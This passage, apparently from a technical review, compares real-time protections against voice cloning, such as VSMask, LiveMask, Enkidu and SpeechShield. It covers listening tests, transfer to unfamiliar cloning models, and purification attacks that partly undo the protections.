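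A prepared loop has the same problem in every pause. Call software could turn the loop down whenever the microphone signal is quiet, but the quiet parts would then have less protection. LiveMask and VoiceBlock largely avoid the problem because they alter the voice itself.

Sudden changes in the noise are also distracting. When protecting against FreeVC and QuickVC, Silence-the-Mimic uses a loss term that keeps the perturbation smooth over time. When Xu removed this term, the predicted scores dropped from 3.80 to 2.74 for FreeVC and from 3.64 to 2.83 for QuickVC, while the rejection rates hardly changed. VSMask joins a new forecast to the last one every 0.4 seconds, and its objective does nothing to smooth the joins.

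### VSMask's frequency weighting

Since VSMask can't follow the masking threshold, it uses a property of hearing that doesn't depend on the speech. The ear is most sensitive between about 1.6 and 4 kilohertz. A tone outside this range has to be stronger to sound equally loud.

The obvious approach would be to put the whole perturbation at low frequencies, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave too little protection. They kept it across the full range and changed the limits instead:

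| Frequency | Limit | Value when ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 kHz | 1.15ε | 0.115 |
| 1.6 to 4 kHz | 0.85ε | 0.085 |
| Above 4 kHz | ε | 0.100 |

The larger changes at low frequencies make up for the smaller ones in the middle. Wang and colleagues chose the weights so that the protection would be as strong as with a single limit.

These adjustments are modest. If the limits apply to plain amplitude, the middle band is 1.4 decibels quieter than before and the low band 1.2 decibels louder. The effect could differ if the spectrogram uses a logarithmic scale, as it does in many cloning models.

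### The VSMask listening test

Wang and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers with normal hearing, aged 20 to 38, to find out whether people notice the noise. Each listened to 12 sets of clips, 4 to 8 seconds long, through the same loudspeaker at about 60 dBA, roughly the level of conversation. They heard the original speech and the protected version, then rated the noise on a five-point scale.

| Rating of the noise | With weighting | Without weighting |
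|---|---|---|
| Inaudible or negligible | About 60% | Less than 50% |
| Conspicuous or unacceptable | Less than 10% | More than 20% |

Listeners rated the noise as unacceptable in only 2 of the 300 answers for the weighted version. The weighting clearly helped, considering how small the adjustments were, but in about four answers in ten, listeners still rated the noise as more than negligible.

The volunteers heard the clean version first, which probably made them stricter than people on a call, who have nothing to compare the sound with. But a noise that is tolerable for eight seconds may become irritating after half an hour, and it might be easier to hear through headphones than from a loudspeaker across a room.

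The volunteers also compared the original voice with clones made by AdaIN-VC and AutoVC. In more than 75% of answers about clones of unprotected speech, they judged the speaker to be probably or definitely the same. In more than 75% of answers about clones of protected speech, they judged the speaker to be definitely different, and nobody was sure that it was the same. The unprotected AutoVC clones were far more convincing than in the tests by Huang and colleagues, perhaps partly because Wang and colleagues converted only between speakers of the same sex.

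A similar test of ClearMask and LiveMask collected more than 550 responses from 28 listeners. According to Wang and colleagues, over 90% of responses rated YourTTS and Play.ht clones of unprotected speech as the same as or similar to the real voice. For clones of protected speech, fewer than 2% rated them as similar and none as the same. These clones sounded hoarse and unstable.

In both tests, listeners could compare the clone directly with the real voice. A frightened parent on the phone can't do that, so these results may overstate how easily people would spot a bad clone.

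### Comparing the scores

The table brings together the software scores for protected speech. ClearMask, Silence-the-Mimic and AntiFake work on finished recordings and are included for comparison.

| Method | STOI | Predicted opinion score | Scoring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSMask | 0.839 | Not given | |
| Enkidu | 0.71 | 3.01 (3.41 before protection) | MOSNet |
| LiveMask | 0.59 | 3.01 | NISQA |
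| ClearMask | 0.65 | 3.12 | NISQA |
| Silence-the-Mimic | 0.89 to 0.95 | 2.86 to 3.80 | NISQA |
| AntiFake, in the ClearMask paper | 0.34 | 2.82 | NISQA |
| AntiFake, standard setting, in Xu's paper | 0.80 to 0.86 | 2.98 to 3.55 | NISQA |

This table doesn't support a reliable ranking of the live methods. Its two AntiFake rows list an STOI of 0.34 in one paper and at least 0.80 in another, a bigger gap than the one between VSMask and LiveMask. The papers used different recordings and surrogate models, and may have set AntiFake up differently.

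The opinion scores are also hard to compare. Enkidu and LiveMask both score 3.01, but different programs produced those scores. Enkidu's recordings scored 3.41 before protection, so the pattern lowered the score by 0.4 points. The ClearMask paper gives no score for unprotected speech, so LiveMask's loss is unknown. Small differences mean little, since MOSNet rated Enkidu's speech slightly higher at a noise level of 0.4 than at 0.3.

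Speech with a low STOI can still be easy to follow. Feng and colleagues report that the speech recogniser Whisper made no errors on Enkidu's protected speech at any noise level, even where STOI was 0.57. The result is surprising, because Whisper usually makes a few mistakes on clean speech, but it suggests that the words remain clear.

LiveMask may sound better than its STOI score suggests, because echoes and missing frequencies both change the loudness pattern that STOI compares. Wang and colleagues also report a quality rating of 3.77 out of 5 for LiveMask and 2.41 for AntiFake. They call this measure PEAQ, which is normally a software standard, but describe it as ratings by listeners. Its scale runs from "very noisy" to "imperceptible noise", which favours a method that adds echoes rather than noise.

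### SpeechShield's −2.5 decibels

The signal-to-noise ratios that Liu and colleagues report for SpeechShield are startling. In their tests with real microphones, the three averages were between −2.46 and −2.60 decibels. At −2.5 decibels:

energy of difference / energy of speech = 10^(2.5/10) ≈ 1.8.

For comparison, *SceneGuard* recommends background noise 10 to 20 decibels below the speech, or between a tenth and a hundredth of its energy.

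However, the difference may not all sound like noise. If SpeechShield's decoder shifts the phase of a frequency, the new waveform no longer lines up with the original, and subtracting one from the other leaves a large remainder. Shifting a steady tone by a quarter of a cycle produces a difference with twice the tone's energy, a signal-to-noise ratio of −3 decibels, although the tone sounds exactly the same. A shift of about 84 degrees would give −2.5 decibels without adding any noise.

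It is unclear how much this explains SpeechShield's figures. Liu and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder partly with mean squared error, which should discourage phase shifts if they applied it to the waveform. Measuring speech passed through the encoder and decoder without a perturbation would show how much of the difference comes from re-encoding.

The naturalness scores, which the software UTMOSv2 predicted on the usual five-point scale, suggest that much of the change is audible. The other two columns describe the clones.

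| Setting | Naturalness | Word error rate of clones | Similarity to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.23 | 27.8% | 0.47 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.52 | 76.9% | 0.24 |
| ε = 0.3 (standard) | 2.12 | 94.8% | 0.11 |
| ε = 0.6 | 1.69 | 103.0% | 0.02 |

The paper is inconsistent about which audio these scores measure. It introduces the table as showing the naturalness of the protected speech, but according to its description of the experiments, the software scored the clones. If the scores are for the protected speech, even the gentlest setting falls well short of 3. Low scores for the clones, however, would be a success for the defender.

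Liu and colleagues also tried giving sound quality more weight. When they gave it at least ten times the standard weight, the signal-to-noise ratio improved to about −1 decibel, but the clones' similarity to the speaker rose above 0.4, high enough that they would usually pass verification.

Running faster makes the trade-off worse. With the prepared start and no further steps, the protection was weaker, yet the ratio of the speech to the difference was −3.09 decibels, so the difference had about twice the energy of the speech.

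### The speaker's own voice

Voice verification software also has to recognize the real speaker in protected speech, but with VSMask, it rejected almost a third of that speaker's recordings. Wang and colleagues suggest echo cancellation as a remedy.

This is reasonable for a phone that plays the perturbation itself, because it has the exact signal to subtract. A smart speaker across the room doesn't have that signal, and neither does a bank that checks a customer's voice over the phone. Sending the signal to the bank would let anyone who intercepted it remove the protection. The customer would have to turn the protection off for the call, or the bank would have to enrol them from protected speech.

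A virtual microphone simplifies the solution on the speaker's own device, because the voice assistant can use the real microphone while the call program uses the protected one.

People might also find it harder to recognise the speaker. Volunteers in the VSMask test rated the noise in the protected speech but answered questions about identity only for the clones. *E2E-VGuard* asked listeners how closely protected speech resembled the original. They gave its sound an average rating of 3.52 out of 5, but the test used only three protected samples.

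### Longer conversations

None of these listening tests covers a long two-way conversation. Listeners rated short clips, and the human transcribers in the Camouflage study did not have to reply. In a meeting, people have to follow an argument, recognise who is speaking and judge when to speak. If several of them use protection, listeners hear several perturbations. People who are hard of hearing or working in a second language may be the first to struggle.

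A more realistic test would have pairs of people solve a problem together over a 20-minute call, with and without protection. Researchers could count how often participants asked each other to repeat something, and ask them afterwards how tiring the call was.

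## Unfamiliar cloning models and attackers who clean the recording

VSMask stopped every clone in its main tests, where the attacker used the model that VSMask had trained against. In practice, though, the defender has to guess which model the attacker will use, and the attacker can try several or clean the recording first.

### Why protection may not transfer

A perturbation makes many tiny changes that all push one encoder's output in the same direction. Another encoder may respond to the same changes differently. As a rough model, suppose that the embedding moves in proportion to the changes and that every element of the spectrogram matters equally. Suppose also that two encoders agree on which way to push a fraction p of the elements. A perturbation tuned to encoder A then has this effect on encoder B:

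effect on B = (2p − 1) × effect on A.

If the encoders agree on 60% of the elements, the changes to the other 40% cancel most of the benefit and leave only 20% of the effect. At 50% agreement, they cancel all of it, which is also why random noise does so little.

Real encoders are more complicated, but they differ in ways that reduce agreement between them. Wang and colleagues point out that AdaIN-VC's encoder takes in 512 frequency bands while AutoVC's takes in only 80, and that SV2TTS was trained on audio sampled at a third of the rate used for the other two.

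While developing ClearMask, Wang and colleagues noticed that perturbations transferred well to unfamiliar models after the first few steps of PGD, then gradually less well with further steps. The loss kept falling for some encoders but stalled or rose for others, a sign that the perturbations were becoming fitted to the quirks of particular models. They therefore optimise against three encoders at once and stop when the loss for any one of them stops falling. A change that works against all three probably affects features of the voice that other encoders also use.

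### VSMask on models it did not train against

Wang and colleagues tested whether VSMask's protection transfers between cloning models by training it against one of their three models and cloning with another. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model used for cloning | VSMask trained against AdaIN-VC | VSMask trained against AutoVC | VSMask trained against SV2TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN-VC | – | 12.8% | 7.3% |
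| AutoVC | 15.0% | – | 15.2% |
| SV2TTS | 10.5% | 0.0% | – |

Without protection, around 90% or more of the clones passed, so most of the effect carried over. But this is a mild test because the models are old and partly related. Two of the figures are also doubtful. The 0.0% contradicts the paper's text, which reports that a few SV2TTS clones passed when VSMask had trained against either of the other models. Some of the clones behind the 15.2% may have failed because AutoVC produces poor audio from recordings at SV2TTS's lower sampling rate.

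The ClearMask paper, by an overlapping team, includes a harder test. Wang and colleagues ran VSMask on three models that neither VSMask nor LiveMask had used in training.

| Cloning model | Average score, unprotected | Clones rejected, unprotected | Average score, VSMask | Clones rejected, VSMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 0.577 | 4.2% | 0.226 | 70.8% |
| DiffVC | 0.532 | 6.6% | 0.239 | 66.0% |
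| AGAIN-VC | 0.366 | 11.3% | 0.181 | 85.8% |

With DiffVC, about a third of the clones passed. An attacker who made three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 71% of the time. Judged only by the average scores, which are all below the 0.25 threshold, the protection would look safer than it is. AGAIN-VC has the highest rejection rate mainly because it is the weakest cloner. VSMask lowered AGAIN-VC's average score by only 0.185, compared with 0.351 for YourTTS.

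The team was presenting a rival method, but it also knew VSMask better than anyone else. Its explanation is that VSMask depends too heavily on the weights of one model, and the paper's other results support this. Attack-VC, which has the finished recording and doesn't need to forecast, had rejection rates similar to VSMask's, at 64.2%, 76.3% and 82.5%. AntiFake, which optimises against several encoders, had rates of 99.8% to 100%. Forecasting therefore seems to weaken VSMask only slightly, and training it against several encoders might solve much of the problem, though there seems to be no published test of this.

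LiveMask's fixed frequency masking uses no cloning model, but it did almost as well as VSMask against these three models, and the complete LiveMask did far better.

### SpeechShield against fine-tuning and against Seed-VC

SpeechShield computes its perturbation with BERT-VITS2. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned that model and four others on the protected speech. Each table cell gives the clones' word error rate, then their similarity to the speaker.

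| Fine-tuned model | Random noise | SafeSpeech | SpeechShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 27.8%, 0.47 | 97.1%, 0.29 | 94.8%, 0.11 |
| VITS | 33.3%, 0.45 | 91.8%, 0.20 | 138.4%, 0.02 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 24.7%, 0.49 | 88.2%, 0.19 | 91.1%, 0.12 |
| GlowTTS | 49.7%, 0.31 | 96.9%, 0.16 | 103.3%, 0.03 |
| StyleTTS2 | 23.6%, 0.47 | 25.8%, 0.37 | 56.6%, 0.15 |

SafeSpeech and SpeechShield both transfer well to VITS and MB-iSTFT-VITS, which are close relatives of BERT-VITS2, and to GlowTTS. StyleTTS2 is much more resistant to the protection. Its clones of speech protected by SafeSpeech were about as intelligible as its clones of speech with random noise. SpeechShield still kept the clones' similarity to the speaker low, but a listener could probably follow a good part of what they said.

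SpeechShield's protection almost completely failed to transfer to Seed-VC, a zero-shot voice conversion model. Over ten trials, the clones averaged a similarity of 0.79 to the speaker and a word error rate of 32%. Liu and colleagues explain that SpeechShield disrupts the fine detail that a text-to-speech model uses to learn how to pronounce words in a given voice. Voice conversion takes its words from another recording and needs only a time-averaged summary of the speaker's voice, which SpeechShield left largely intact.

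They then added a loss that acts on this summary:

embedding loss = max(0, cos(E(p), E(x)) − m)

Here x is the original speech, p is the protected speech, E is a speaker encoder and m is a margin between 0 and 0.2. The loss is zero once the similarity between the two embeddings falls below m. With this loss, the clones' similarity dropped to 0.19 and their word error rate rose to 78%.

This is a large improvement from one extra loss term, but ten trials are few. The 0.19 may also somewhat overstate the protection, because the encoder used in the loss is of the same type as the one that measured the similarity. Still, the higher word error rate suggests that the clones really were damaged. Liu and colleagues consider this version outside the scope of their paper, and their main results on speed and denoising are for the version without the extra loss. For calls, those results would be more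 useful for the version with the extra loss, because zero-shot cloning is the more likely threat.

### Current cloning models

Most of the models in these tests are several years old, but RVCBench is more up to date. Jin and colleagues applied Enkidu, SafeSpeech, a SafeSpeech variant called SPEC, and POP to recordings from LibriTTS, then cloned the voices with 18 open models, including FishSpeech, F5-TTS, CosyVoice 2 and Qwen3-TTS. Some of these represent the voice with audio tokens instead of a single embedding. Of the four protections, only Enkidu is designed mainly for real-time use.

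Jin and colleagues conclude that protective perturbations substantially reduce the performance of current models, so the newer designs are not immune. But they conclude the same about ordinary background noise, which is not a reliable protection. A clone can become noticeably worse and still pass verification or fool a relative. Their benchmark also includes plain random noise, so readers can check how much a protection adds beyond making the recording noisy.

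Protection could also weaken as cloning models improve, even if no developer sets out to defeat it. The benchmark treats failure on perturbed audio as a weakness in the cloning model, alongside failure on noisy or accented speech, and its results are meant to help developers build more robust models. Someone with a legitimate reason to clone a voice from a recording made in a busy café needs a model that ignores irrelevant sound. Such a model may also ignore part of a protective perturbation.

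### Simple filters

All three main live approaches have good published results against simple processing, although LiveMask's are for its offline version.

Wang and colleagues applied a basic denoiser and four transformations from WaveGuard, a defence against attacks on speech recognition, to speech protected by VSMask. This processing made clones from AdaIN-VC slightly worse, lowering their similarity from 0.096 to between 0.073 and 0.090. They explain that a speech recogniser copes well with degraded audio, whereas a cloning model needs the details that the processing removes.

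Feng and colleagues tested Enkidu against four kinds of processing. Reducing the audio to 8 bits or rebuilding it from a mel-spectrogram had little effect. In one case, the deep protection rate on ECAPA-TDNN rose from 69.0% to 75.9%, a difference of two of the 29 test clips. Wiener filtering and resampling weakened the protection slightly, but the deep rate stayed above 60% in most cases. In those cases, up to about 40% of the clones could still pass, which gives the attacker a good chance.

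Neither paper reports how the same processing affects clones of clean speech, so part of the apparent resistance may come from damage to the recording. *SceneGuard* also lacks this comparison. After simple denoising, the similarity between its protected speech and the original fell from 0.937 to 0.745. The paper counts this drop as stronger protection, but the processing might have lowered the similarity of clean speech as well.

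Wang and colleagues tested ClearMask against four simple transformations and against an attacker who knows that it adds reverberation and tries to undo it. Neither approach recovered a usable voice. The researchers credit this partly to frequency masking and style transfer, which destroy information that an attacker can't restore. LiveMask leaves out style transfer and applies the same filter to everything a person says, so it may be easier to reverse.

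### Stronger purification

De-AntiFake is the systematic test of purification, in which the attacker cleans the protected speech before cloning it. Fan and colleagues combined three protection methods with six zero-shot cloning methods. They favored the defender by giving it full knowledge of the cloning model. The attacker doesn't know which protection the defender used, and may suspect protection only because the recording sounds odd or the first clone is poor.

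Fan and colleagues found that existing purification tools already neutralise a considerable portion of the perturbations. But these tools also make different people's voices more alike and shift each voice away from its clean version, so the clones are worse than clones of unprotected speech. They then developed PhonePuRe, which reduces this distortion and did better than the earlier tools across the protections and cloning methods tested. They warn that current protections may give people a false sense of security.

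Fan and colleagues describe three protections individually, Attack-VC, VoiceGuard and AntiFake, and all three need the finished recording. The study is therefore probably not a direct test of any live method, but there is little reason to expect live methods to do better. VSMask, a live method, uses almost the same objective as Attack-VC and has less information about the speech.

Liu and colleagues later compared several cleaning tools, including PhonePuRe. They cleaned protected speech with each tool, fine-tuned BERT-VITS2 on the result and measured the clones. Each cell again gives the word error rate, then the similarity. The top row comes from the main comparison in the same paper.

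| Cleaning tool | SpeechShield | SafeSpeech | AntiFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8%, 0.11 | 97.1%, 0.29 | 49.0%, 0.25 |
| Wiener filter | 80.2%, 0.22 | 62.2%, 0.25 | 47.8%, 0.30 |
| Demucs v3 | 92.9%, 0.13 | 51.2%, 0.30 | 34.1%, 0.39 |
| AudioPure | 87.6%, 0.18 | 66.1%, 0.28 | 35.1%, 0.41 |
| PhonePuRe | 71.2%, 0.27 | 45.5%, 0.39 | 24.8%, 0.51 |

Demucs, a widely available model for separating sounds, halved the word error rate of the SafeSpeech clones. The rate for clean speech was 16%. In a smaller test on one speaker, the clones' rate fell from 91% to 32%. *SceneGuard* reports that in the SafeSpeech developers' own results, denoising also raised the clones' average similarity from 0.204 to 0.284, past the usual threshold. *SceneGuard* describes this as a loss of protection of up to 42%, but the two figures give a 39% increase in similarity.

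PhonePuRe was the most effective tool against all three protections. Even when it was used on recordings protected by SpeechShield, the resulting clones had an average similarity of 0.27. Many of them would therefore pass verification, although their words were still badly garbled.

### Tying the noise to the voice

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier perturbations are easy to remove because they are largely unrelated to the voice. SafeSpeech's noise resembles random hiss spread over the speech, with the harmonics still visible underneath, so a denoiser trained on voices can keep the harmonics and discard the rest. SpeechShield puts its noise on the harmonics and in the gaps between them, where a denoiser can't remove it without also removing part of the voice.

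In one example sentence, Demucs removed most of SafeSpeech's noise but left much of SpeechShield's. Disturbing only the harmonics did not work well because denoisers could rebuild them from learned patterns. Liu and colleagues therefore added the flatness loss, which spreads the noise more widely.

The argument is plausible, but the location of the noise may not be the only reason for the large gap between SpeechShield and SafeSpeech in the table. SpeechShield's changes have more energy than the speech itself, which leaves less of the original to recover. Comparing several noise placements at equal loudness would show how much the harmonics matter. It would also be the most useful result for calls, where callers would not accept noise as loud as the voice.

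The denoising table is for SpeechShield at its standard setting, which takes ten steps per recording. The version fast enough for conversation skips these steps and uses only the prepared perturbation. With this version, denoising with Demucs lowered the word error rate from about 70% to 60% and the similarity from about 0.30 to 0.21. The drop in similarity is surprising, but a denoiser can damage the voice while removing noise. Liu and colleagues report no result for this version with PhonePuRe.

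In RVCBench, Jin and colleagues also use Demucs to denoise speech protected by each of the four methods before cloning it again. This makes the benchmark useful for evaluating Enkidu, whose own tests used only simple processing.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker may also know how the protection works. Liu and colleagues simulated one who guesses SpeechShield's objective and tries to recover the original voice, using a speaker recognition system as a guide. After 50,000 queries to that system, the clones' similarity rose only from 0.12 to 0.17, and their word error rate fell from 95% to 86%. In another test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the protected speaker together with four unprotected ones. The similarity rose from 0.13 to 0.24, just short of the usual threshold, probably because the model learned from the clean voices what speech should sound like in general.

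Retraining a cloning model on protected speech, so that it learns to ignore the perturbation, could be a more powerful attack. Wang and colleagues tried this with AdaIN-VC and found that it took more than 20 days, 150 times as long as normal training, and made the model worse at ordinary cloning. They consider it impractical for attackers. That is true for someone planning a single scam, but one person could retrain a model and publish it for everyone else to download.

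Wang and colleagues didn't test VSMask against attackers with full knowledge of the system, and they accept that such an attacker might recover the original speech. They also leave purification with diffusion models, as in AudioPure and PhonePuRe, to future work.

### What is different about live speech

These experiments mostly treat each recording separately. Someone who records a meeting or a stream has several advantages over someone who downloads a short clip.

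The recording is usually long. Most cloning models gain little from more than about 12 seconds of speech, but in RVCBench some of the stronger ones, including CosyVoice 2, continued to improve. More importantly, a long recording lets the attacker choose which part to clone from. An hour of speech contains 360 ten-second stretches. If the protection failed on one stretch in a thousand, independently of the others, there would be a 30% chance of at least one failure in the hour. If it failed on one in a hundred, the chance would be 97%. A dropped forecast, a stalled program or a moment spent speaking away from the loudspeaker could cause such a failure. The attacker doesn't need to know where it is, because they can clone from different stretches and compare the results by ear.

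An average rejection rate does not show this risk. A method that protects 99% of clips may protect far fewer than 99% of one-hour meetings.

Repetition also helps the attacker, because averaging enough speech can reveal a fixed pattern. Wang and colleagues note that pauses are an even simpler weakness, since the recording then contains the pattern with no voice over it. The attacks on Enkidu processed one recording at a time, so they didn't exploit either weakness. VSMask's forecasts change with the speech and should be harder to isolate than its fixed opening pattern.

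Live speech also leaves no time for checking. Before posting a video, a careful user can clone the protected version with several models, run it through a few denoisers, and start again with a stronger perturbation if a clone sounds like the speaker. In a call, other people have the audio as soon as the device sends it. Testing the software on older recordings would reveal a complete failure, but not a brief failure in the next call. The software could mute the microphone whenever a forecast is late. That would prevent some failures but leave gaps in the conversation, and it wouldn't detect a perturbation that arrives on time but works badly.

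### Why there is no formal guarantee

All of these results are empirical. They show that certain attacks failed on certain recordings, but a new model or cleaning tool may still succeed. A formal guarantee would prove that no attack within a clearly defined class can produce a convincing clone. Wang and colleagues state that VSMask offers no such guarantee. They mention other work that gives formal guarantees for disguised speech through differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much an output can reveal about one person. Enkidu's proof covers only the timing of its pattern, not unknown models or purification.

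A guarantee would be hard to obtain because protected speech, as Fan and colleagues define it, must still sound like the speaker. If friends can recognise the voice, the recording must contain the information that identifies it. A perturbation can hide that information from today's encoders, but a model that processed speech more as people do could use it to clone the voice. Systems that conceal the speaker's identity from everyone avoid this conflict, but few people want their voice to be unrecognisable when they call their family.

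Fan and colleagues also found that it was difficult to compute a perturbation that survived purification, even when the defender had complete access to the purification model, including its gradients. A real defender knows much less about the model and, in a live call, has a fraction of a second to respond.

An attacker can also save a recording and wait for better tools. A person's voice changes slowly, so the recording remains useful for years, and its protection has to withstand every tool that appears during that time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that new generations of text-to-speech models may weaken SpeechShield. Someone who saved speech protected with AntiFake when it came out in 2023 could have cleaned the file with PhonePuRe two years later. In the comparison above, this cleaning raised the clones' average similarity from 0.25 to 0.51. Updating the protection software would have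 protected only speech recorded after the update.
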